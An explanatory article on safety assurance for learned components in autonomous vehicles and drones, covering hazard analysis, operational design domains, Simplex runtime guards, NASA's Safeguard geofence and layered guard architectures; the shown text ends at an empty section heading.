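# Knowing the limits of learning-based components in safety-critical autonomous systems

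## How safety-critical systems are assured and what learned components change

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment. Examples include aircraft flight controls, railway signalling, nuclear shutdown systems and anti-lock brakes. Over several decades, engineers have developed methods for building such systems and for justifying, before the public depends on them, the claim that they will seldom fail dangerously. These methods depend on people having written down what each critical part must do and being able to explain how it does it. Self-driving cars, unmanned aircraft and mobile robots now contain parts that do not meet these conditions, because their behaviour comes from training on data.

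The National Academies, which advise the United States government on science and engineering, give a broad account of the resulting problem as it stood at the end of 2024 in their consensus study *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). The committee's main finding was that machine learning and safety engineering have developed as separate communities, with different methods, standards and cultures. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report on a 2024 workshop of researchers who build and verify robots, describes the assurance of autonomous systems as still unresolved.

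### Faults, errors and failures

Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, and engineers consider a system safe when its risk is below a level that society tolerates. Assurance means justifying a claim that a system will not fail harmfully more often than a stated rate. For catastrophic failures of an airliner, that rate is about once in a billion hours.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines three terms that the field still uses to describe how things go wrong. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error. Suppose a programmer enters the wrong value for tyre grip on wet roads. The wrong value is a fault, which lies dormant in dry weather.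 On the first wet day, the software computes too short a braking distance, which is an error. If the car then runs into the vehicle ahead, that is a failure. If the driver brakes in time, the error, like many others, does not lead to a failure.

Engineers can intervene at each link of this chain. They can try to keep faults out of the system, catch errors before they cause a failure, or make failures harmless, as when a defective train stops. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes fault avoidance as the primary strategy of conventional safety engineering and error tolerance as the second, used mostly for hardware breakdowns. It adds that some of the worst accidents happened wholly or partly because components that each met their requirements interacted in a way nobody had foreseen.

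### The classical process

The process starts with hazard analysis. A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm, and analysts try to find every hazard before the system is built. In HAZOP, an established method, they take each output of the design in turn and use a list of guidewords to consider what might happen if that output were late, wrong or absent. They also have to consider operator mistakes and the unexpected interactions just mentioned. The work is skilled but inexact, especially for systems that do new things, because analysts have little experience to go on.

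For each hazard, the designers look for a way to eliminate it or reduce its risk. If the hazard is fire, they can remove fuel and ignition sources. Where that is impossible, they can install a fire suppression system, but then they have to analyse what happens if it fails. After several rounds of this, they have a set of requirements, which state what the system must bring about in the world, and the assumptions about the world on which those requirements depend. A requirement for a level crossing might be that its barriers are down whenever a train is within a certain distance, assuming that no train exceeds a certain speed. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, these assumptions are often the most difficult and fault-prone part of the process.

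The designers then define the architecture. They divide the system into components, specify how each should behave, and separate the few that safety depends on from the many others. This separation, known as partitioning, stops a fault in one component from spreading to others. It also keeps the critical components small, which matters because complexity both causes faults and hides them. Programmers then implement the design, often discovering new hazards that send the team back to the requirements.

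Three checks follow:

- Intent: the specifications are correct and complete with respect to the requirements.
- Correctness: the implementation is correct and complete with respect to the specifications.
- Innocuity: anything in the implementation that does not derive from the requirements has no unacceptable effect. A team that needs a few trigonometric functions will usually install a whole mathematical library, and must show that the remainder is harmless.

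The scheme comes from a proposal for certifying civil aircraft in the United States. Other industries have their own standards. Many textbooks draw the sequence as a V, with requirements and design down the left side, implementation at the bottom, and verification and validation up the right side.

The team gathers its results in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim. An assurance case about safety is usually called a safety case. Its top claim might be that a train will not pass a red signal more often than a given rate. The argument repeatedly divides this claim into subclaims until each one rests on evidence, such as a test result or an analysis. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes the safety case as the most widely used approach for autonomous systems that include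 machine learning. For these systems, the team starts with the safety requirements of the whole system, works out how each component could contribute to a hazard, and sets requirements for each component.

Reviewers find an assurance case for a conventional system convincing because they can understand how the system works. That understanding makes them confident that the system has few or no faults, and they infer that failures will be rare. Tests support this inference but cannot replace it when the permitted failure rate is very low.

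### Learned components, perception and action

A conventional component is one that people design and program to a specification, so they can examine and explain how it works. For example, an engineer can read through every step of an unmanned aircraft's geofence. A navigation system computes the aircraft's position, a program compares it with the boundary of the permitted airspace, and a guidance system turns the aircraft back if it crosses that boundary.

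A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a written specification. An example is a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images without anyone having written a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical parameters, of which there may be billions, to reduce the network's mistakes on a set of example images. ISO/PAS 8800, the international specification on AI in road vehicles, has a slightly wider scope and covers any model that makes inferences "without being completely defined by human knowledge". In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) read this as including some older expert systems as well as everything that learns from data.

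An autonomous vehicle must perceive its surroundings and act on what it perceives. Perception turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a local model, the system's current picture of the road layout, signs and signals, where other road users are, and what they seem about to do. Action uses the local model to plan and carry out a manoeuvre. It also requires knowledge of how things move, such as braking distances and human reaction times, which designers can program by hand or obtain by training. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) note in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* that both perception and action usually rely on machine learning.

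A planner that works perfectly can still cause an accident if the local model is wrong. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. According to the timeline that Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce, the radar first registered her as a vehicle, 5.6 seconds before impact. The perception software then classified her as "other", a vehicle, a bicycle, unknown and a bicycle again. Because the label kept changing, the software never established where she was heading. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute this to a particularly poor method of combining sensors. They write that developers now use better methods, but that nobody knows how to assure the behaviour of those either.

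### Why the process stalls

The check of intent compares a specification with the requirements, but a learned component has no specification in the usual sense. Its training data determines its behaviour, but this data is always an incomplete substitute for a specification because no one can collect every possible camera image paired with every possible lidar scan. Engineers have to assume that an input between two training examples will produce an output between theirs. The National Academies point out that this smoothness is hard to ensure for some learning algorithms.

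Engineers also cannot easily write the missing specification. For example, they do not know how to define, in terms of pixels, when an image contains a car. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adds that this is mostly why engineers choose machine learning, because it can work from examples when they cannot write a full specification. The classical process therefore helps least with the functions for which learned components are most useful.

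Checking correctness and innocuity requires examining how a component works internally, but large neural networks are opaque. Troubitsyna and colleagues observe that engineers have fault models for conventional hardware and software. These are tested theories of how such parts work and fail, and engineers use them to decide what to control and what to test. There is no adequate theory of this kind for learned components. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a network that mistakes a cat for a dog. A programmer cannot trace the mistake to a line of code and correct it there, because nobody knows what the individual parameters mean. Checking innocuity would involve separating the parameters that serve the requirements from those that do not, which nobody can do for the same reason. Researchers have begun to link clusters of artificial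 neurons to recognisable concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby judge this still some way from the understanding required for assurance.

Perception would remain imperfect even if engineers could interpret the network. A distant object in fog or darkness gives an ambiguous signal, and a camera cannot see round a corner. The rest of the error comes from learning itself, which is statistical and rarely removes every mistake, even on the training data. A National Academies committee compares the 97.0 percent accuracy of an image classifier from 2019 with the 99.9999999 percent it gives as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The comparison is rough because the classifier is old and the share of photographs it mislabels is not a rate of dangerous failures. Designers must still expect errors in perception and plan the rest of the system accordingly, as the committee concludes.

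### Where the errors come from

Gaps in the training data are the most obvious cause. Nolte and colleagues consider a hypothetical case in which a pedestrian steps out from between two parked cars. If the developers never considered that the vehicle must deal with hidden areas, they will not have collected and labelled images of them, and the network will have had no examples to learn from. The remedy in this case is to require that the data set contain labelled hidden areas.

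A network can do badly on rare cases even when the training data include them, because training usually minimises the average error. If ten pedestrians in a set of ten thousand use wheelchairs, a detector that misses all ten can still find 99.9 percent of the pedestrians.

A network may also exploit a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the training images but is unrelated to the task. The National Academies mention, without giving a source, a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. Such a system can do very well in tests if the test photographs share the pattern, and then fail on a bear in a summer forest. Engineers can check for this by altering the backgrounds of test images and seeing whether the answer changes.

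Wrong labels are a more mundane source of error. For object detection, an annotator draws a box around each object in each training image and names the object. If a box is missing or misplaced, or a name is wrong, the network learns something false. There is so much data that developers often use another AI system to label it, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not regard data labelled this way as high quality.

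Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which a component trained and the data it meets in use. The National Academies distinguish three ways in which it comes about:

- Data-to-real shift: the system enters conditions that the training data covered poorly. A network that has trained on clear pictures of stop signs has difficulty with stop signs in harsh weather. This is the consequence, in operation, of a gap in the data.
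- Sim-to-real shift: the developers trained the component in simulation, often because real examples of a dangerous situation are hard to collect, and the simulation differs from reality.
- A change in the mix: cases that were rare in training become common. A medical imaging system that learned from the patients of a university hospital makes more mistakes in a hospital that treats mainly veterans or people from rural areas.

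Distribution shift affects learned control as well as learned perception. Drones whose controllers were trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) beat the Swiss drone racing champion. According to the National Academies, the human champions won easily after the organisers altered the track slightly.

The last cause is the environment in which the system operates. A closed world is an environment that engineers have fully mapped and modelled, such as a fenced-off production line. A public road is an open world, where the system will encounter things that did not exist or that nobody had thought of when training ended, such as a new type of vehicle. The system then has to detect that the object is novel, which it can only do imperfectly, and respond with caution. Afterwards the developers have to collect data on the new vehicle, retrain the perception components and perhaps change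 the planning software. The National Academies treat this continual cycle as a requirement for any system that operates in an open world.

Deliberate interference can make these problems worse. In 2018 researchers put stickers on stop signs, which caused a network to classify them as speed limit signs. Much research has gone into making networks robust against small changes like these, but robustness only means that the output stays the same under them, and that output can still be wrong.

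Researchers disagree about how far learning is to blame for all these difficulties. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of autonomous vehicles, argues that machine learning "breaks the Vee". Nolte and colleagues reply that much of the difficulty comes from the open world. In their example of the parked cars, the developers overlooked the hidden pedestrian when they described the environment, and a hand-written program based on the same description would have had the same flaw. Better analysis of the environment would therefore help with part of the problem whichever technology the designers choose. The problems they regard as specific to learned components are opacity, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and dependence on properties of data sets such as labels and coverage.

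### The operational design domain

Since no one can list everything that may happen on a road, developers restrict the conditions under which they claim the system is safe. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as types of road, weather, speed and time of day. A car might drive itself only on dry motorways in daylight. Engineers commonly define an ODD using a taxonomy, such as the one in the standard ISO 34503, which is a tree that branches from general concepts into increasingly specific features. They then use the ODD to derive design requirements, generate test scenarios and analyse risks (*Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, 2026).

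Operational design domains (ODDs) are hard to apply in practice. Participants in a seminar reported by Troubitsyna and colleagues identified the lack of specification and consistency in industry's ODDs as a critical issue. Another problem is that an ODD describes the world in human terms, such as "light rain", while a learned component's competence depends on the images it was trained on, so the limits of the two may not match. A car can be well inside its ODD while its pedestrian detector is processing a scene unlike anything in its training set.

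### What it means to know the limits

Knowing the limits of a learned component can mean knowing the conditions in which it works. An operational design domain (ODD) is an attempt to state those conditions for the whole system, and the nearest equivalent for a single component is the coverage of its training data.

It can also mean knowing how often the component fails within those conditions. This depends on the operational profile, which is how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs will measure an accuracy of 94 percent, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86 percent. In Germany, where there are about four cats to every three dogs, the true figure is 90.7 percent. Both testers calculated correctly, but neither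 measured the accuracy a customer there would get, because their test sets did not contain cats and dogs in that ratio.

Finally, it can mean knowing how good the evidence is for either of these. A developer may state that a pedestrian detector works in dry daylight, measure that it misses one pedestrian in ten thousand, and have little reason to trust the number because all the test images came from one city. Nolte and colleagues trace this uncertainty about the assurance itself to uncertainty about the environment, the sensors and the system, and say that developers can reduce it but not eliminate it. Developers also cannot measure all of it in advance. The validity of a learned component depends on the assumption that the training data vary in every way that will matter later, and according to the National Academies nobody can check this assumption before deployment.

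Engineers have responded in three broad ways, which they often combine. One is to trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with conventional components, known as guards, that check its output during operation and step in when it is about to break a safety rule. Another is to assure the learned component itself, through careful training, analysis and testing, well enough that the safety case can rely on it. The third is to judge the whole system by its operating record, such as the distance a fleet has driven without a crash.

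## The case for guarding learned components with conventional technology

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby argue for trusting learned components as little as possible. Both have worked on the assurance of critical software for decades, Bloomfield at City St George's, University of London, and Rushby at SRI International. They call their position, set out in a report revised in June 2025, the dependability perspective. On this view, a system's safety should rest only on parts that people understand, which excludes learned components.

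### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the principle behind the classical process, that strong assurance requires understanding because testing alone cannot justify claims of very low failure rates. The best evidence that such assurance can succeed comes from aviation. According to *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify its systems against their safety requirements. Engineers verify these systems mostly by reviewing, automatically analysing and testing the code. Where modern aircraft have failed, the requirements were at fault. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, did not address the hazard of a single faulty sensor. The record therefore supports the use of conventional components, but it also shows that a guard built to a mistaken requirement would enforce that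 requirement.

The next premise is that learned components do not allow this kind of understanding. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) explains the problem under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. To check that a program does nothing beyond its requirements, developers run tests derived from those requirements and then look for code that no test has exercised. This method fails for a neural network because nobody can trace any part of its code to a requirement. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the necessary understanding infeasible in most current applications, but they welcome research that might change that.

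If both premises hold, engineers cannot rely on keeping faults out of a learned component. They must assume that it will make errors, and they must stop those errors from causing harm. In the safety case, they give the component little or no assurance credit, which means that the argument for safety depends little or not at all on the component behaving well. Engineers have done this before when they needed to use commercial software of uncertain pedigree in cars and other critical applications, surrounding it with parts they could vouch for.

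The last premise is that keeping a system safe can be much simpler than making it perform well. Operators of a nuclear plant define safe operation by limits on a few quantities, such as pressure, temperature and coolant flow. A protection system can enforce those limits without detailed information about the reactor core. Similarly, a guard on an aircraft only has to establish that the aircraft will remain somewhere it can be kept safe, not whether the autopilot has chosen the best route. If the guard is simple enough, engineers can assure it by conventional means and make a strong claim about the whole system while assuming very little about the learned part.

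This last premise is the most open to challenge. It clearly holds where a few measurable quantities define safety, but it is much less certain where the guard has to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles.

### "Safe use of AI" and "safe AI"

In their position paper *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe a choice between "safe use of AI" and "safe AI". Safe use of AI means engineering the whole system so that it stays safe when the AI is wrong. Safe AI means making the learned component itself reliable enough to depend on. They observe that developers turn towards safe AI as the role of learned components grows from "AI just does perception" to "AI does everything". Bloomfield and Rushby think this shift is in the wrong direction, because efforts to make an opaque component trustworthy seldom produce credible assurance.

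They call the opposing view, which aims at safe AI, the trustworthiness perspective. A project's position on the spectrum between the two views depends on how much assurance credit its safety case gives to learned components, from none at the dependability end to full credit at the trustworthiness end.

Most practical designs fall somewhere between the two perspectives. A self-driving car might have a guard that uses learned perception, with a simpler conventional guard behind it in case that perception fails. Even near the dependability end, where the safety case does not depend on the pedestrian detector being good, careful training is worthwhile because a better detector causes fewer emergencies. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both perspectives have merit and that systems that must perceive their surroundings need some of each.

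### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for guarding a complex controller is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. A high-performance controller, which can be as complex as the designers like, normally runs the machine. A fallback controller performs less well but is simple enough to verify. Switching logic, also simple and verified, selects which controller runs the machine.

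To build the switching logic, designers first define the safe states, such as every position inside an aircraft's permitted airspace. They then work out the recoverable region, which contains every state from which the fallback can keep the machine safe from then on. This region is smaller than the set of safe states. For example, a car travelling at 100 km/h towards a wall five metres away is still in a safe state because it has not crashed, but no fallback can stop it in time.

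The switch must therefore happen while the machine is still in the recoverable region. Suppose the logic checks the machine's state *x* at regular intervals, and let *T* be the time until the next check plus the time needed to switch. Let Reach(*x*, *T*) be the set of all states the machine could get into within that time, whatever the high-performance controller commands. If *R* is the recoverable region, the rule is:

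- if Reach(*x*, *T*) lies entirely within *R*, leave the high-performance controller in charge;
- otherwise, switch to the fallback now.

If the machine starts in the recoverable region, the rule keeps it safe indefinitely, because at each check either every state it can reach before the next check is recoverable, or the fallback takes over while recovery is still possible. This guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the high-performance controller, which is why Simplex suits learned components so well.

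It does make assumptions about everything else. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which Sha co-authored, states them formally for its own version of the design. The guard must never approve an unsafe action, and the machine must start in a region where the guard can always find a safe action that keeps the machine there. A hovering drone can usually meet the second condition by landing, but a car cannot meet it if a child runs out three metres in front, however well the car's switching logic works.

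Finding the recoverable region is often the hardest part of the mathematics. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues treat it as a key step in setting the switching condition. They use barrier certificates, which are functions of the machine's state that prove it cannot enter an unsafe region while the fallback is in control.

### The aviation standard

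Simplex is the basis of an aviation standard, ASTM F3269, which ASTM International first approved in 2017 for unmanned aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), describes runtime assurance as an alternative or supplement to assuring every component at the design stage. Runtime assurance keeps a system safe by checking and overriding it during operation. The standard calls the unassured component the complex function and the fallback the recovery function. A safety monitor controls the switch between them. An input manager first checks incoming data for impossible or inconsistent values, so that a broken sensor does not cause the monitor to select the wrong function.

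Designers using the standard draw two boundaries. The outer one marks the limit of acceptable behaviour, and the guard has failed if the aircraft crosses it. The recovery function takes over when the aircraft reaches the inner one. The gap between them must allow for every delay from the first sensor reading to the end of the recovery. Designers should also keep false alarms to an acceptable rate and prevent rapid switching between the two controllers.

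One of the standard's examples is a system on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters that takes control and pulls up when a crash into the ground is imminent. The unassured component here is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. The guard works the same way whether a person or a neural network is flying.

### A geofence worked through

Safeguard, a geofencing system that NASA developed for small drones, shows how the switching rule works in practice. In *SAFEGUARD*, Young, Dill and colleagues explain that the operator loads the edges of the permitted airspace before the flight, setting a hard boundary that the drone must never cross. Inside it, Safeguard continually calculates a terminate boundary, based on how far the drone could travel after an order to end the flight. A warning boundary further inside gives the autopilot a chance to turn back.

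This example uses assumed values to show the size of these margins. A drone is flying level towards the hard boundary at a height of 30 metres, and its fallback is to cut power to the motors. Without air resistance, it takes √(2 × 30 / 9.81), or about 2.5 seconds, to reach the ground, and it keeps moving forward as it falls. Checking and cutting the power takes up to half a second, and the measured position may be wrong by up to three metres. The warning distance is 1.5 times the terminate distance.

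| Speed | Travel during delay | Travel during fall | Position error | Terminate distance | Warning distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 1.0 m | 4.9 m | 3.0 m | 8.9 m | 13.4 m |
| 6 m/s | 3.0 m | 14.8 m | 3.0 m | 20.8 m | 31.2 m |
| 8 m/s | 4.0 m | 19.8 m | 3.0 m | 26.8 m | 40.2 m |

At 8 m/s, a guard that acted only when the drone was 20 metres inside the boundary of its permitted airspace would be too late. The margins also reduce the usable airspace. Above a field 100 metres wide, a drone moving at 8 m/s could use only the central 20 metres without triggering a warning. At 2 m/s, it could use about 73 metres.

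Braking would need less room than falling. A multirotor drone that tilts back by 30 degrees slows at about 5.7 m/s² and stops from 8 m/s in less than six metres, compared with almost 20 metres for the fall. However, braking requires a working autopilot and motors, and a faulty autopilot may have caused the emergency. Safeguard therefore sends its warning to the autopilot but its terminate signal to a separate mechanism, which may cut the power or release a parachute.

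Young and colleagues tested Safeguard on an eight-rotor drone at NASA's Langley Research Center. In one series of flights, they left it disconnected from the controls and repeatedly flew the drone across the boundary. Safeguard produced no false alarms and no missed detections. In another series, the drone flew along a road at 8 m/s and a height of 30 metres towards a prohibited zone above a junction. Each time it reached the warning boundary, it stopped and backed away. The first warning came furthest from the zone because the drone was moving fastest at that point.

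The team then simulated an autopilot failure, in which the drone did not respond to the warning and kept flying. Safeguard triggered a landing at the terminate boundary, and the drone stayed out of the prohibited zone. The researchers chose a landing for these flights to avoid damaging the drone. In a separate demonstration that NASA describes, Safeguard cut the power and the drone fell into a net.

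These flights covered only a few situations, and confidence in Safeguard comes mainly from its design. Safeguard runs independently of the autopilot and has a second source of position data in case GPS fails. It uses two different methods to calculate whether the drone is about to cross a boundary, and the developers verified the algorithms with mathematical proofs. The developers still had to improve their estimates of stopping distance to account for different aircraft and for wind, which could carry a falling drone beyond the calculated margin.

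The geofence is a favourable case because the guard needs only the aircraft's position, which conventional navigation can provide. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a system assuredly guarded, since neither the guard's perception nor its actions depend on learning. If the guard needs a learned component, usually for perception, they call the system unassuredly guarded.

### The nuclear plant's ladder of protection

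A conventional guard for a car could be a radar that triggers emergency braking. It can be simple, but it might brake hard often enough to make the car unpleasant or even dangerous to use. Nuclear engineers face a similar problem, because an emergency shutdown is disruptive and expensive. They deal with it by arranging protection in layers.

The operational control system runs the plant efficiently and is designed to run it safely. If the plant drifts towards the edge of its normal range, a limitation system intervenes to bring it back without stopping power generation. If this fails and the plant exceeds a safety limit, a shutdown system starts a safe shutdown. The plant's safety case depends on the shutdown system, which engineers assure to the highest level. The limitation system can be much less dependable, and it is useful because it almost certainly reduces the number of shutdowns.

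All three layers in a nuclear plant use conventional software. Bloomfield and Rushby propose the same three-layer arrangement for machines with learned components. Suppose a self-driving car identifies an object ahead as an empty cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A conventional emergency system would detect only an obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. A middle layer with its own learned perception could also treat the object as an unidentified obstruction, but early enough to change lanes, which keeps the ride acceptable. The assurance still comes from the emergency system.

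### Eight architectures

Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight ways of combining learned components and guards. In each, learned perception builds the local model and a learned action component plans what to do. The designs use two kinds of guard. An action guard checks each planned action against the same local model. A backup guard uses its own conventional sensing and can override the commands to the brakes, steering or other controls.

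They also distinguish levels of assurance. As a rough guide, weak assurance supports a failure rate of one in a thousand, modest assurance one in a million, and strong assurance one in a billion.

1. Learned perception and action with no guard. This design has no assurance from the dependability perspective, because safety rests entirely on components that nobody can explain.
2. A backup guard added to the learned components. The backup guard provides assurance because it does not rely on anything learned. The design suits a geofenced aircraft. For a car, the developers would have to show that the guard covers enough hazards and intervenes acceptably, since conventional software can build only a crude picture of a road.
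3. An action guard without a backup guard. Engineers can verify the action guard's program, but they cannot assure the system, because the guard uses the same local model as the planner. If perception misses a pedestrian, the guard will approve a path straight through her.
4. Both an action guard and a backup guard. The backup guard provides the assurance. The action guard catches many bad plans earlier, so the backup guard has to intervene less often.
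5. Two different perception systems with separate local models, one for the planner and one for the action guard. The guard may now notice something that the planner's perception missed. However, nothing compares the two models, and the guard still relies on learned perception without assurance, so the system has none either.
6. Two different perception systems that contribute to a single local model, with an action guard. The model has weak assurance, on the argument that systems with different designs and training data will seldom make the same mistake, although researchers dispute how far this can be relied on. The action guard's program may be fully verified, but the system as a whole can be no better assured than the model.
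7. Two perception systems that share a local model, an action guard and a backup guard. The backup guard provides the assurance. The use of two perception systems now has to support only the lesser claim that the backup guard will seldom be needed.
8. The same design with several backup guards, each specialised for particular conditions. An assured detector identifies the current conditions and selects the matching guard. The selected guard and the detector together provide the assurance.

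Bloomfield and Rushby consider architectures 4, 7 and 8 the most attractive, in ascending order. All three have an assured backup guard and at least one further layer that reduces the demands on it.

Reducing those demands lowers the reliability the guard needs. Suppose the learned layers let a car get into danger once in 1,000 hours, and the backup guard fails on one such occasion in a million. The car then has an accident about once in a billion hours, provided the guard is no more likely to fail in the situations that defeat the learned layers. If the car got into danger every hour, the guard would have to be a thousand times more reliable to achieve the same result, and the passengers would face an emergency stop every hour.

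The ranking is based on reasoning about how errors would spread through each design. Bloomfield and Rushby present no trials of the eight architectures and recommend that researchers build and evaluate concrete examples.

### Micro-ODDs

The specialised guards in architecture 8 depend on dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into smaller parts called micro-ODDs. Each micro-ODD is a set of conditions chosen to suit one method of detecting danger and one way of responding to it, whereas an ordinary ODD applies to the whole system.

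Guards that each cover a narrow driving situation should produce fewer false alarms and less disruptive interventions than a single guard, which would have to compromise between situations. In dense traffic, for example, forward-looking radar and emergency braking may be enough, because speeds are low and the danger is usually the vehicle in front. On a motorway the guard has to detect hazards from further away, so it could use cameras with conventional image processing and respond by reducing speed.

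The weak point is the detector that chooses between the guards, since a mistake would activate the wrong one. Bloomfield and Rushby expect its task to be fairly simple and think that conventional software, or learned software that can credibly be trusted, could perform it. They have not demonstrated this, and recognising when one set of conditions changes to another may be harder than telling a motorway from a city street.

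### Changing the task

Designers can sometimes avoid the perception problem by changing what the machine has to do. An autonomous shuttle bus needs sophisticated learned perception if it shares a road with cars and pedestrians, but not if it runs on an isolated track. On the track, the guard can mainly monitor things such as the shuttle's position and speed, which conventional sensors measure well. Many robots can likewise work inside a "virtual cage", a boundary that a conventional system enforces like a geofence.

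Designers have to consider this change while they are still deciding how the system will be used. It also removes some of the benefit of autonomy, because a shuttle on an isolated track cannot take passengers to their doors, and building the track adds cost. For a fixed route between an airport's terminals, this may be a better choice than trying to assure a vehicle that can drive anywhere.

### Objections and replies

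Guards can be expensive, since a second channel may need its own sensors, computers and software. Bloomfield and Rushby note that assuring the most critical aircraft software typically costs more than developing it. But a guarded design is meant to confine the expense of strong assurance to a small part of the system. ASTM lists lower cost as a benefit of its approach, because developers can improve the complex function after certification without repeating as much of the approval process. This would be especially valuable for learned components, which developers retrain often. The hardware can also be small. Young and colleagues estimated that a rugged version of Safeguard would weigh about eight ounces (230 grams), although even that is a considerable load for a very small drone.

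Guards also reduce performance. Bansal and colleagues, who support runtime assurance, describe the limited performance of safety monitors as a major bottleneck. In their earlier design for cars, the guard could respond only by stopping the car completely. The main planner may also have to avoid safe manoeuvres that would set off the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this effect and conclude that engineers must design all the layers together, so that differences between them do not cause needless interventions.

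A related objection is that those interventions are abrupt. A guard with better perception could recognise danger earlier and respond more gently, but better perception usually means learned perception, which engineers cannot assure. Bloomfield and Rushby describe themselves as torn between crude guards that can be assured and smoother ones without that assurance. They reply that dangerous situations may arise in many ways, but at the last second there are only a few useful responses, essentially braking and swerving. A simple guard could therefore be acceptable if engineers can show that it always chooses the right one. They also propose adding the middle layers and specialised guards described above, so that crude interventions become rare.

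Designers can also make the guard intervene less abruptly. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts Simplex, which switches to another controller, with a filter that gradually adjusts the original controller's commands to keep them within safety limits. Near a geofence, such a filter could slow the drone's approach to the boundary while still letting it fly alongside.

Cofer describes an intermediate solution that his team at Collins Aerospace demonstrated on an aircraft moving along runways and taxiways. A neural network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline. Monitors based on GPS, conventional image processing and inertial sensors checked that the aircraft would stay on the pavement. They could command it to continue normally, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve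 its estimate, which avoided some unnecessary stops. In an afternoon test, the team deliberately used a network trained only on morning images, and the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. As with the geofence, this worked because conventional sensors could measure the relevant danger.

A fundamental objection to this approach is that it adds complexity. Every guard adds parts that can fail, and its interventions can cause harm. A car that brakes for an imaginary obstacle may be hit from behind, and a drone that cuts its motors may fall on someone. Extra layers also make unforeseen interactions more likely, and such interactions have caused some of the worst accidents.

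Bloomfield and Rushby reply that guarded systems require careful engineering and that the safety case must cover the guards as well as the components they protect. It must show that the guard detects danger correctly, that its response is safe, and that the two work properly with the rest of the system. ASTM similarly requires designers to detect failures in the guard, prevent harmful jolts when control switches between controllers, and ensure that exactly one controller is in charge at any time.

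These measures help only if the guard is simpler to verify than the component it protects. Cofer raises the possibility that it won't be as a potential problem for runtime monitors in general. Safeguard meets this condition easily, since checking a drone's position against a boundary is far simpler than flying the drone. For a car in city traffic, whether the guard is simpler depends on how much it has to perceive.

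## The case for assuring the learned component itself

A guard without learned parts works well for a geofence, where safety depends on position alone, but less well for an emergency brake for pedestrians. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes such a brake, called SMIRK, which the team built to study the problem. Its radar detects that something is in the car's path, and a neural network decides from a camera image whether it is a pedestrian. The team's hazard analysis found that SMIRK could kill someone either by missing a pedestrian or by braking hard for something harmless, which the driver would have no chance to counteract. A brake that relied on radar alone would miss fewer people, but it would also brake for harmless objects such as traffic cones.

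If only a learned component can make a distinction on which lives depend, the system's safety depends on that component, even if the safety case gives it no assurance credit and so leaves the dependence unexamined. This is the main argument for what Bloomfield and Rushby call the trustworthiness perspective. Safety engineers at the University of York have built a method on it. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue that autonomy "does not subvert existing safety processes", but that engineers must supplement those processes where machine learning is used for perception and decisions.

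### How much credit a component needs

The safety case may need to claim less reliability for the learned component than airliner failure rates suggest. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains how to work out the reliability required of a network that detects stop signs. Engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They then divide that number by the number of signs the car will meet in that distance to get the permitted probability of missing any one sign. The camera delivers many frames as the car approaches a sign, so the network can miss the sign in some of them. In the example, the network must find the sign in 95 percent of frames within 80 metres, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report a non-existent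 sign in less than 1 percent of frames.

Suppose the car will stop in time if the network finds the sign in at least one of five frames. If the network had an independent 5 percent chance of missing the sign in each frame, its chance of missing it in all five would be 0.05⁵, or about three in ten million. But successive frames look almost alike, and whatever hides the sign in one will probably hide it in the next. If the misses always came together, the chance of missing all five would be 5 percent. The usefulness of a per-frame miss rate therefore depends on how the misses cluster, which developers have to measure.

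### AMLAS, stage by stage

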